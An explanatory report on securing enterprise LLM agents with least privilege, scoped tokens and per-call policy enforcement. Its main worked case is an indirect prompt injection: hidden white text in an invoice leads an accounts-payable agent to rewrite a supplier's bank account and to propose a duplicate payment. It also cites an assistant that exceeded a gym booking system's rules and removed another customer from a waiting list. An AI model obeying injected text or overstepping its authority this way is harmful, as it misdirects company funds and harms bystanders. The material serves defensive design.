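# Least privilege, just-in-time authorisation and ranked policies as defences for enterprise LLM agents

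## How an agent with company access can be turned against the company

A large language model (LLM) agent combines a language model with software that lets it carry out tasks by calling outside tools. Companies connect agents to mail, files, databases and payment systems to look up and change records and start payments on behalf of staff. The text an agent reads while it works can change what it does next, so anyone who can get text to it, including a stranger who sends an email, gains some influence over how it uses its access to company systems.

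Three defences limit that influence, and companies can use them together. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its present task needs. Just-in-time authorisation means granting authority for a sensitive transaction only when it comes up, limiting that authority to the one transaction, and letting it expire soon afterwards. Ranked policies give instructions and rules an order of precedence that text from outside the company cannot override.

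Chatbots posed a milder form of this problem because a person read the answer and decided what to do with it. Zhao and Lin (2026) point out in *DEPUTYBENCH*, a test of authorisation in business agents, that an agent can act on company data directly, without a person first deciding what to do.

### One loop, one stream of text

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from the user. It may then fetch background documents from a store of company knowledge, and it may reason in writing about what to do. Next the model produces a tool call, a structured request containing a tool name and arguments, such as `get_order(number="PO-311")`. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, which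 is all the text the model has to work from. The loop repeats until the task is complete.

The model writes requests that ordinary software carries out, so it never accesses a database or a bank directly. An enforcement point, which is separate software outside the model, can sit between the model and the software that carries out its requests, and allow or refuse each tool call.

An agent is vulnerable because its context holds the system prompt, the user's request and every tool result in one sequence. Developers label the parts, but the labels are text too, and as Wang and colleagues explain, the model still processes everything together, so untrusted input can imitate trusted input.

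Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by giving the database its command and its data separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns security staff against expecting the same fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

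Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it in as a user, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. David C gives the indirect example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Companies have particular reason to worry about the indirect form because the attacker needs no account or login.

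An agent cannot ignore everything it reads. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent asked to summarise an entry in a software project's issue tracker. The agent finds that the entry depends on another one and summarises both. The user didn't ask for the second summary but would probably be glad of it. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

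### Invoice 1042

In a hypothetical but ordinary company, an accounts-payable agent reads supplier email, matches invoices to purchase orders, edits supplier records and proposes payments. The company set it up in a hurry, and it runs under a single service account that can read the whole shared mailbox, edit every field of every supplier record and add payments to the daily batch.

An email arrives from supplier 17 with invoice 1042 attached, for 4,800 euros. The goods have arrived, and the invoice matches the order. But an attacker who broke into the supplier's mailbox has added a line to the PDF in white type on a white background. In it, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks and tells whoever processes the invoice to update the account number on file before paying.

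A clerk asks the agent to process the morning's invoices, and the loop begins:

1. The agent calls the mail tool. The result contains the email and the full text of the PDF, white line included, because the software that extracts the text ignores colour.
2. The agent looks up the purchase order. Supplier, goods and amount all agree.
3. The context now holds the clerk's request to process the invoice and a line that presents new bank details as part of processing it. The model writes `update_supplier(id=17, iban=...)` with the attacker's account number. The service account has write access, so the database accepts the change.
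4. The agent proposes a payment of 4,800 euros to supplier 17. The payment system takes the account number from the supplier record, as it always does.
5. The clerk checks the batch, which lists supplier 17, invoice 1042 and 4,800 euros. All of that is correct. The clerk releases the payment, and the money goes to the attacker.

The service account had permission for every call, so the attacker didn't need to steal a company password or break any of the company's software. The altered record also stays in place, so payments for supplier 17's later invoices will go to the attacker until the supplier asks about the missing money, even if those invoices contain no hidden text.

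Suppliers do change banks, and a genuine notice would read much like the forged one. Neither a model nor a person can tell from the invoice alone whether the change is real. Confirming it requires information from another source, such as a call to the supplier on a phone number the company already has.

Researchers have described and tested frauds very close to this one. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes a hidden injection in a legitimate-looking invoice that swaps the vendor's account number for the attacker's. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), human attackers repeatedly arrived at the same trick, a plausible invoice with the malicious request added at the bottom and no role-play or other trickery. On one test case, it worked against all four models they targeted. It also worked against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, where more elaborate prompts posing as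 official instructions often failed.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) compares crude prompt injections with ones that present the dangerous action as a step needed to finish the user's task. With the second wording, the share of trials in which the model attempted an unauthorised action rose from 28% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from 3% to 46% for Mistral Large. Across 27 models, the average for this wording was 60% among twelve cheaper models, which a company might well choose for high-volume invoice work, and 19% among fifteen flagship models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored zero. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal, but a zero against a fixed set of attacks is still weak assurance, because attackers get much further when they tune their text to a particular model or defence.

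### Whose authority did the agent use?

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authenticating, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorising, which is granting a principal access to something. A principal is anything that can hold permissions and be held accountable for their use, such as a person, a service or, now, an agent. The company's mail server could correctly authenticate the email, because it did come from supplier 17's mailbox. But no step in the trace checked whether a supplier's email was authorised to change a bank record. The database checked only that the service account could write to the record.

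The same paper lists eight principles for designing protection, on a page reproduced in Levchenko's university course material, *CSE 127* (2017). Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit damage, since a program that makes an error can harm only what it can reach. The principle also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

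Two of the other principles apply directly to agents. Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object, which for an agent means every tool call. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a list of what is permitted tends to block someone, who complains, while a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed.

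An agent whose access is turned against the company is a "confused deputy", a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

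According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks in this way into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user could not then have made the compiler write to the billing file, because they had no token for that file to give it.

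With invoice 1042, the white line directed an agent that had the authority of the company's service account. Zhao and Lin see the same pattern in business agents generally, because an agent's access is usually far broader than that of any one person who sends it requests. They add that even an honest employee may ask for something that company policy does not allow at that moment. Preventing all prompt injection would therefore solve only part of the problem. David C argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but an LLM is "inherently confusable", so designers should concentrate on limiting the harm a confused one can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends addressing both malicious text and the agent's authority, because filtering the text alone treats a symptom, while limiting authority without modelling untrusted influence deals with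 only part of the cause.

Industry guidance classes much of this as excessive agency, a category from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output to cause damaging actions, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The usual root causes are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The accounts-payable agent has all three. It has a tool for editing supplier records although its job is only to match and pay invoices, its account can change every supplier's bank details, and those changes take effect without anyone confirming them.

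Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams fighting injection hard, which means few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried it yet. The ranking of excessive agency has stronger support. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

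### What each defence decides, and what the attacker can reach

Least privilege limits what the agent may do. If the agent that processes invoices cannot write to the bank-details field, step 3 fails whatever the model writes. But least privilege cannot remove a permission the job requires. If the agent's job includes proposing payments, injected text could still cause it to propose paying invoice 1042 twice.

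Just-in-time authorisation determines whether a specific transaction may happen now. If supplier 17 really does move banks, somebody has to change its bank details. The permission to do this could cover only that supplier and the new account number, last a few minutes, and be granted only after a person has confirmed the change by phone.

Ranked policies determine whose instructions count, and the ranking takes two forms. An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by source, with the operator above the user and the user above tool output, and developers train a model to follow it. A model that does so treats an instruction in white text on an invoice as part of the invoice and does not act on it. A policy hierarchy is a set of layered rules in which a lower layer may narrow what a higher layer allows but never widen it. If software outside the model enforces a company-wide rule that no email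 can change a bank account, neither a department's settings nor an invoice can relax that rule.

All of this assumes an attacker who controls content but not code, as in Mellafe Zuvic's threat model, which fits the example well. The attacker can write emails, attachments, web pages, support tickets and anything else that comes back as a tool result, but cannot alter the tools, the enforcement software or its rules. The language model is also untrusted because, although it acts on the company's behalf, the attacker may control its output at any moment.

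The rules must not come from model output at any stage, because the text that corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the rule meant to block that call. The broad-access agent breaks this requirement in step 3, because it can edit the supplier record that the payment system uses to determine which account is genuine.

Christodorescu and colleagues trust enforcement software over a well-trained model because a probabilistic check might refuse correctly 99% of the time, and an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly adds that spotting a disguised instruction is an open-ended problem because attackers can always invent new disguises, while checking whether a transfer exceeds a fixed limit has a definite answer. The amount on invoice 1042 was right, so a transfer limit would not have caught it, but a list of verified accounts would have, provided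 the agent could not edit the list.

The threat model includes an LLM that somebody has tampered with during training, because an enforcement point handles a bad tool call the same way whatever caused it. It excludes an attacker with a stolen administrator password, an employee who edits the rules and a bug in the enforcement software.

### AgentDojo and the two measures

Evaluating a defence requires legitimate tasks, attacks on them and a way to score both. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a common test bed made of simulated office software: a workspace with mail and calendar, a Slack-style messaging system, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has a state, such as an inbox or a list of transactions, and tools that read or change it.

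A user task is a plain request, such as one in the banking suite to pay the bill in a file called `bill-december-2023.txt`. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in placeholders in the data, at points where an outsider could realistically write. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases, and the four environments together had 97 user tasks and 629 cases at launch. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

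After each run, ordinary code checks the state, for instance whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a second language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker reaches their goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. AgentDojo measures utility both without attacks and under attack, where a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. Neither attack success rate nor utility means much alone, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

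The choice of tasks can make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full, so a defence that makes the agent disregard its tool results barely reduces its performance. In accounts payable it would reduce performance a great deal, since the amount, the due date and the order number all come from the supplier's document. The choice of attack can have the same effect. *AutoDojo* (2026) examines a filter that cuts a fixed attack's success rate on the bill-paying task to zero by stripping out a conspicuously tagged block of text, and then tests the filter against attacks written to get past it.

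Published attack success rates also differ in what they count. If the model proposes the change to supplier 17's bank details and an enforcement point refuses it, Mellafe Zuvic, who counts attempts, would score a success for the attacker, while AgentDojo would score a failure because the state has not changed. *GreyZone* (2026), which tests a banking assistant with a note planted in an invoice, is also stricter than an attempt count, because it excludes payments that the assistant has proposed but the user has not confirmed. In one of its runs, the assistant had selected a payee and a payment method when it stopped to ask the user for confirmation, as its system prompt required.

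## Giving the agent an identity and deciding whose authority it uses

When the accounts-payable agent changed supplier 17's bank details, the database recorded only that the service account had made the change. It did not record which clerk the agent was working for, or whether an agent or a person had made the call. A company has to decide whose permissions an agent is using before it can narrow those permissions.

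### Own, delegated or combined authority

An agent can act under its own identity, with its own account and the same permissions for every user. This suits a job with no user present, such as matching invoices to orders overnight. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has an extension for agents that work this way. The drawback is that the agent can become a confused deputy, using its permissions to do something for a user who lacks them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns of this risk. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand.

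An agent can instead act under a user's delegated authority, with whatever access that user has. A clerk then gains no extra access by going through the agent. But clerks can usually do many things that have nothing to do with invoices, and text hidden in an invoice could cause the agent to do any of them.

Combined authority avoids both problems. The agent has its permissions, the clerk has theirs, and a call succeeds only if both sets allow it. In the example company, it might look like this:

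| Action | Agent | Clerk | Agent acting for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | All regions | Northern region | Northern region |
| Propose a payment | Up to 10,000 euros | Up to 5,000 euros | Up to 5,000 euros |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | Yes | No |
| Read the clerk's own personnel file | No | Yes | No |

This clerk is allowed to change bank details, so under delegated authority alone the white line on invoice 1042 would still get them changed. Under combined authority the database rejects the change, because the agent has no such permission. The clerk's limits apply too, so the clerk cannot use the agent to look up another region's orders. Combined authority does not block an action that both the clerk and the agent are allowed to take, such as proposing a payment.

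The company cannot combine permissions this way while it uses a shared service account, because calls from that account carry no information about the clerk. Microsoft warned in guidance of July 2026 that if several agents share a secret, nobody can tell which of them acted, and revoking access is slow and incomplete. It adds that teams consistently fail to settle whether an agent acts as itself, as the user or as some mix, and discover this omission during an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action appears under a trusted identity.

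### How the agent gets a token for one service

Combined authority works only if each call identifies both the clerk and the agent. Companies usually do this with OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to a system on someone's behalf without sharing that person's password. An authorisation server issues an access token, a string of data that the agent's software attaches to its calls. The model doesn't need to see the token and shouldn't, because anything in its context could end up in an email.

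OAuth token exchange, defined in a standard called RFC 8693, lets software trade one token for another with a different or narrower use. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* builds on the same idea. For the clerk, it would work as follows:

1. The clerk logs in through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts. The agent's software receives an ID token, which is a signed statement of who the clerk is.
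2. The software sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for access to the payment service. The identity provider checks company policy, such as the clerk's groups and role. If the policy allows it, the provider issues a signed grant for that service.
3. The software presents the grant to the payment service's authorisation server. That server checks the grant's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and returns an access token.
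4. The software attaches the access token to each call to the payment service.

The contents of an access token for this job might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-204",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.example.com",
  "scope": "payments:propose",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy..." }
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, `sub` names the clerk whose authority the agent is using, and `act` names the agent making the call. The scope, meaning the actions and resources the token permits, covers proposing payments but not releasing them. The token expires at the time in `exp`, which limits how long a thief could use it.

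The audience, `aud`, ties the token to one service. Without it, an attacker who compromised the mail server could take a token the agent sent there and use it on the payment service. The agent's software names the target service when it requests the token, and that service must reject any token issued for another.

Even so, an ordinary token is a bearer token, which means that anyone who copies it can use it at the right service until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) prevents this by tying the token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software creates the pair and keeps the private key, and the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token, under `cnf` in the example. For each call, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The payment service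 checks that the signature matches the fingerprint and that the statement matches the call. A thief who finds the token in a log file therefore cannot use it without the private key. But DPoP does not stop an agent hijacked by injected text, because the agent's own software will sign any call the model proposes.

After all these checks, the payment service still has to apply its own rules for this clerk and this agent. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake. Microsoft also wants every downstream service to check permissions again on each call, because any service that assumes another has already checked becomes the weakest point.

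### The first credential

The agent's software has to prove its identity before anyone will issue it a token, and that proof is itself a credential. A company in a hurry might use a permanent key in a configuration file for this, but anyone who finds the key can get the same access as the agent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the bootstrap paradox and resolves it by separating identity from authority, which a permanent key combines. A bootstrap identity proves only which software is running. The agent receives authority to act after a separate check of the user, the policy and the requested call.

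SPIFFE, a framework for giving software cryptographic identities, can supply the bootstrap identity without a secret stored in advance. A service on the machine checks facts about the program making the request, such as which account started it and which software image it came from. If these match an entry that an administrator registered, the program receives a short-lived certificate with a name such as `spiffe://example.com/prod/invoice-agent`. In the process described by *Agent Identity Security*, an article from the access-control company Permit.io, the agent then presents its certificate and the clerk's delegation to a credential broker, which checks company policy and issues a token that works for one service and lasts a few minutes.

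Someone who steals the certificate can therefore ask the broker for tokens, but still needs a valid delegation and gets only what the policy allows. The broker becomes an obvious target, so the company has to protect it. The method also depends on the company controlling the machines. *Authorization Architectures* lists proving an agent's identity outside controlled infrastructure as an open problem.

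Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Binding Agent ID* that keys leave another gap, because holding a key doesn't show who is operating an agent or whether someone has replaced its code. Their prototype checks the operator's biometrics, registers the agent on a blockchain and produces a mathematical proof that the running program matches the registered one. These checks could help when agents from different companies deal with each other. They would not have helped with invoice 1042, because the clerk was the legitimate operator and nobody had replaced the agent's code.

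### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) determine what many agents' credentials look like in practice. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision dated 28 July, makes authorisation optional. Tool servers reached over the web should follow its OAuth rules if they support authorisation, while servers running locally through standard input and output take their credentials from the environment. A company therefore cannot assume that a tool has proper access control just because it uses MCP.

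Where the rules do apply, the agent's software must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must verify that the token was meant for it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it received. If the purchase-order server needs data from another system, it has to obtain a separate token for that system. Otherwise, that system might accept the token as already checked, and its logs might show the wrong source for the request.

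Short token lifetimes are only a recommendation. The core rules also specify bearer tokens and don't list DPoP among their standards, so a company that wants DPoP has to confirm that both its agent software and its tool servers support it.

Under MCP's guidance, a client should start with a minimal set of scopes and request more when an operation needs them. For example, if the agent first contacts a finance server without a token, the server returns a 401 error naming `invoices:read`, and the agent's software requests only that scope. When the agent later tries to propose a payment, the server returns a 403 error naming `payments:propose`. The software then requests a new token that includes this scope and retries the call, up to a limited number of attempts.

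Two details of these rules can undo the advice. First, if the server's initial refusal doesn't specify any scopes, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. The specification intends that list to be minimal, but a carelessly configured server may list every scope it offers. Second, when the software asks for more scopes, it should request its old ones again so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents this as support for long-running work, which it is, but it also means that the agent's access grows as it works. An agent that gained `payments:propose` for one invoice still has it when it opens the next, which may come from an attacker. Microsoft advises returning to minimal permissions when the workflow ends, which a company can do by discarding the token after each invoice and starting again.

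The name of this process, step-up authorisation, is also misleading. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, points out that it deals with missing scopes and does not check that a person is still present. In its example, an agent calls a tool that deletes a production database. The call proceeds because the token is valid and includes an administrator scope that the user granted three hours earlier.

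In the standard Model Context Protocol (MCP), each employee authorises each server individually. The enterprise extension, whose token steps appear above, moves those decisions to the identity provider. Administrators can then set access centrally and cut off a departing employee in one place, and employees don't see a consent screen for each server. MCP's maintainers have declared the extension stable. Okta is the first supported identity provider, and Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code are among the first clients. However, access follows the employee's groups and roles, which on its own is closer to delegated authority than to combined authority, so the company still has to add limits specific to the invoice agent.

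### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, and permissions can widen when they do. *Authorization Architectures* describes how this could happen with invoices. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request, but not the read-only restriction, to a finance sub-agent. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service accepts the call. The service can authenticate the sub-agent but cannot tell that the user authorised only a summary.

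To prevent this, each agent in the chain should receive less authority than the one before it. If the accounts-payable agent uses a sub-agent to extract text from PDFs, authority could shrink like this:

- The clerk can do everything the job allows, including changing bank details.
- The invoice agent, acting for the clerk, can read the invoice mailbox and the northern region's orders, and propose payments of up to 5,000 euros.
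- The document sub-agent can read the attachment to invoice 1042 for the next five minutes.

Token exchange can produce the sub-agent's token. The authorisation server receives the invoice agent's token and proof of the sub-agent's identity, and issues a token with a narrower scope and a shorter life. The new token can record the whole chain:

```
"sub": "clerk-204",
"act": {
  "sub": "document-reader",
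  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

RFC 8693 puts the current actor on the outside and nests earlier actors inside. Builders should check the order, because the example in *Agent Identity Security* reverses it, and a service following the standard would read that example as naming the planning agent as the caller. Under the standard, earlier actors are also for information only, and a service should not use them to decide access. The chain helps an investigator work out what happened, but it does not limit a sub-agent's authority. The authorisation server has to do that by refusing to issue a sub-agent a broader token than its parent's.

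Macaroons, an older type of token, let any holder add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient, before passing the token on. *Authorization Architectures* also describes newer proposals that apply the same idea to agents, but says they are at an early stage and depend on tool servers adopting common formats.

With the narrow token, an attacker whose hidden text takes over the document sub-agent gains almost nothing, since the sub-agent can only read a file it was already reading. But narrowing the sub-agent's permissions does not control what it returns to the invoice agent, which can propose payments, and that result may contain the attacker's text.

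### Where the official guidance agrees and differs

Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named owner and a documented purpose. The identity should stay the same from task to task so that the company can keep track of the agent and manage, suspend and retire its identity. The agent's entitlements, such as an extra role, a token or an approval, should be temporary. Otherwise it would have standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force whether or not the current task uses them.

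The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agree that each agent should be a distinct principal, and they give more detail on how an agent should prove its identity. Each agent should have its own keys or certificates, and both ends of every connection should authenticate each other. A registry should list all approved agents, and systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on it. The agencies would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and would let them delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain.

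Microsoft and the agencies differ most on what agents should be doing at all. Microsoft would let an agent delete or export data, subject to additional approval. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read literally, would rule out an agent that proposes payments. But they also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they appear to expect some organisations to go further. For accounts payable, the cautious approach would be to let the agent match invoices and leave payments to the clerk.

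The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far published mostly questions about agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or depend on the task, a question on which Microsoft has already taken a position. They also ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They list OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the standards they might use in a demonstration. Their paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which describes the demonstration project as planned.

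NIST is also adapting its general security controls for AI. The page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated in October 2026, still lists the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposed. The title follows an executive order telling US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A company that needs rules now will have to work from the other guidance and the technical standards.

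### What a valid token cannot show

Suppose the example company does all of this, and the white line on invoice 1042 now contains an instruction to make a second payment of 4,800 euros to the supplier's genuine account, supposedly to replace one that failed. The agent proposes the payment. The token identifies the clerk and the agent, has the right audience and scope, and has four minutes left. The DPoP signature is correct, and the amount is within both limits. Every identity check passes, although the clerk never wanted to pay twice. The token proves that the clerk let the agent propose payments, but it doesn't show which payments the clerk wanted.

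The same gap can appear without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It did what the user had asked, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and it could not undo the change.

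*Agent Identity Security* proposes adding the purpose of the task to the agent's credentials, so that a service can refuse calls that do not fit. This would stop an agent whose purpose is to summarise invoices from making a payment, but it would not stop the duplicate payment, because the clerk did ask the agent to pay invoices. To catch the duplicate, the payment service would need a record of which invoices the clerk meant to pay and how many times, from a source other than the email the agent had just read. *Authorization Architectures* also notes that services lack a common vocabulary for describing the purpose of a task.

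## Limiting tools, arguments and data to the task

The agent's token allowed it to propose payments, so a second payment for invoice 1042 passed every identity check. To refuse that payment, the company needs rules about individual tool calls that cover which tools the agent may use for the task, which argument values it may supply, and which data it may get back.

### Showing a tool and authorising a call

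Developers usually restrict an agent by choosing which tools to list for the model. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating and distinguishes it from per-call authorisation, where software decides whether each call may run, given its argument values. The accounts-payable agent needs `propose_payment` on its list, but the list doesn't control whom the agent pays or how much.

Frameworks often also check that arguments have the right type, for example, that an amount is a number and an account is text. This catches malformed calls, but an attacker's account number would pass the same check as a supplier's.

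In 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of the agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. None of the three had a default check that compares argument values with a policy before the tool runs and refuses calls that don't comply. LangChain looks up the tool by name and runs it with the input the model supplied. Developers can attach callbacks that observe the call, but a callback's return value does not stop it. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and runs it. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit the available actions and the reach of the access key, but within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and redirect address.

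A demonstration used a mock merchant system and a fixed model output, `update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)`. LangChain's normal code path ran the call and changed the payout account. Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement point, ScopeGate, refused the same call because `acct_ATTACKER_999` was not on the operator's list.

The audit covers the default behaviour of particular versions of public code. Developers can add the missing check, and Stripe's hosted service may have checks that aren't visible in the public toolkit. But a company that installs one of these toolkits without adding the check has no per-call authorisation on its own side.

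### Rules for the accounts-payable agent

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* would apply least privilege to the list of tools, to each use of a tool, to its arguments, to the data it returns and to any authority the agent passes on. For the example company, the rules might look like this:

| Tool | Calls the enforcement point allows | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | Messages in this morning's invoice batch | Supplier, invoice and order numbers, amount, due date |
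| `get_order` | Orders in the northern region | Supplier number, goods, amount, unpaid balance |
| `get_supplier` | The supplier named on the order | Name and status, but no bank details |
| `propose_payment` | Supplier matches the order; amount is within 5,000 euros and the order's unpaid balance; no earlier payment for this invoice | Accepted or refused |
| Anything else, including `update_supplier` | None | A refusal |

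Step 3 of the attack now fails because no rule allows `update_supplier`. The model cannot redirect a payment through `propose_payment` either, because that tool has no argument for an account number.

Limiting the returned data also helps. If `read_invoice` returns only five short fields, the white line never reaches the model that proposes payments. The attacker might still get a false value, such as a higher amount, into one of the fields, but the enforcement point compares the amount with the order.

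The duplicate payment fails because invoice 1042 has already been paid. If the attacker renumbers the invoice as 1042-R, the payment still fails because the order has no unpaid balance. For both checks, the enforcement point reads the company's payment records and ignores anything the model wrote about them. Checking the arguments alone would not be enough, since a second payment can have the same supplier and amount as the first.

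*LEANGUARD* (2026), a system for writing agent rules in the proof language Lean, includes checks of this kind. One template of eight rules covers all its test applications in the DTap benchmark. The template lists the permitted tools, fixes the form of their arguments, and adds application checks such as balances and budgets. It can also require the agent to look at a resource before changing it, and it caps the total number of calls. A Lean proof shows that every call the rules allow names a listed tool and has a valid grant for each of its effects. The policy for a simulated retail service with 16 tools has only 17 rules and takes up 97 lines.

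Refusal has to be the default for errors as well as for unlisted tools. An early version of ScopeGate refused payments above a set ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic found that the value NaN ("not a number") got through, because the test for whether an amount is greater than the ceiling is always false for NaN. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. It refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, along with 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal. In a separate test it allowed all ten legitimate calls, too few to show how often it would block real work.

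Rules on a tool's arguments work best when the tool is narrow. If the company gave the agent a general `run_query` tool that accepts any database command, the enforcement point would have to work out what each command does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that the precision of such checks depends on how well the rules map to the requests and objects at the point of enforcement. Even good rules cannot detect a false invoice that matches a real order and stays within the order's unpaid balance.

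### How Progent writes and updates rules

Fixed rules suit an agent with one job, but a general office assistant may summarise email in one task and send it in the next. Under a single policy that allows both, an injected message could cause the assistant to send the inbox to a stranger. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task and ordinary software to enforce it.

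A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. For a request to pay invoice 1042 for 4,800 euros, the policy might be:

```
forbid update_supplier when { true }
allow  get_order       when { number == "PO-311" }
allow  propose_payment when { supplier == 17 and amount <= 5000 }
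```

For each proposed call, the software finds the rules for that tool and tries the `forbid` rules first. If none applies, it looks for an `allow` rule that matches and blocks the call if it finds none. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can try another way to finish the task. A rule can instead specify that the software stop the agent or ask the user what to do.

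In Progent, a model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so the model has not yet seen any text from an attacker. But the request may not contain all the information the agent needs. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first policy permits only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent now needs tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

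After each tool call, Progent may update the policy in three steps:

1. A language model decides whether the call could justify an update. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, which might contain an attack.
2. If the answer is yes, a language model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver compares the new policy with the current one. If the new policy only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. If it adds any, someone or something has to approve it.

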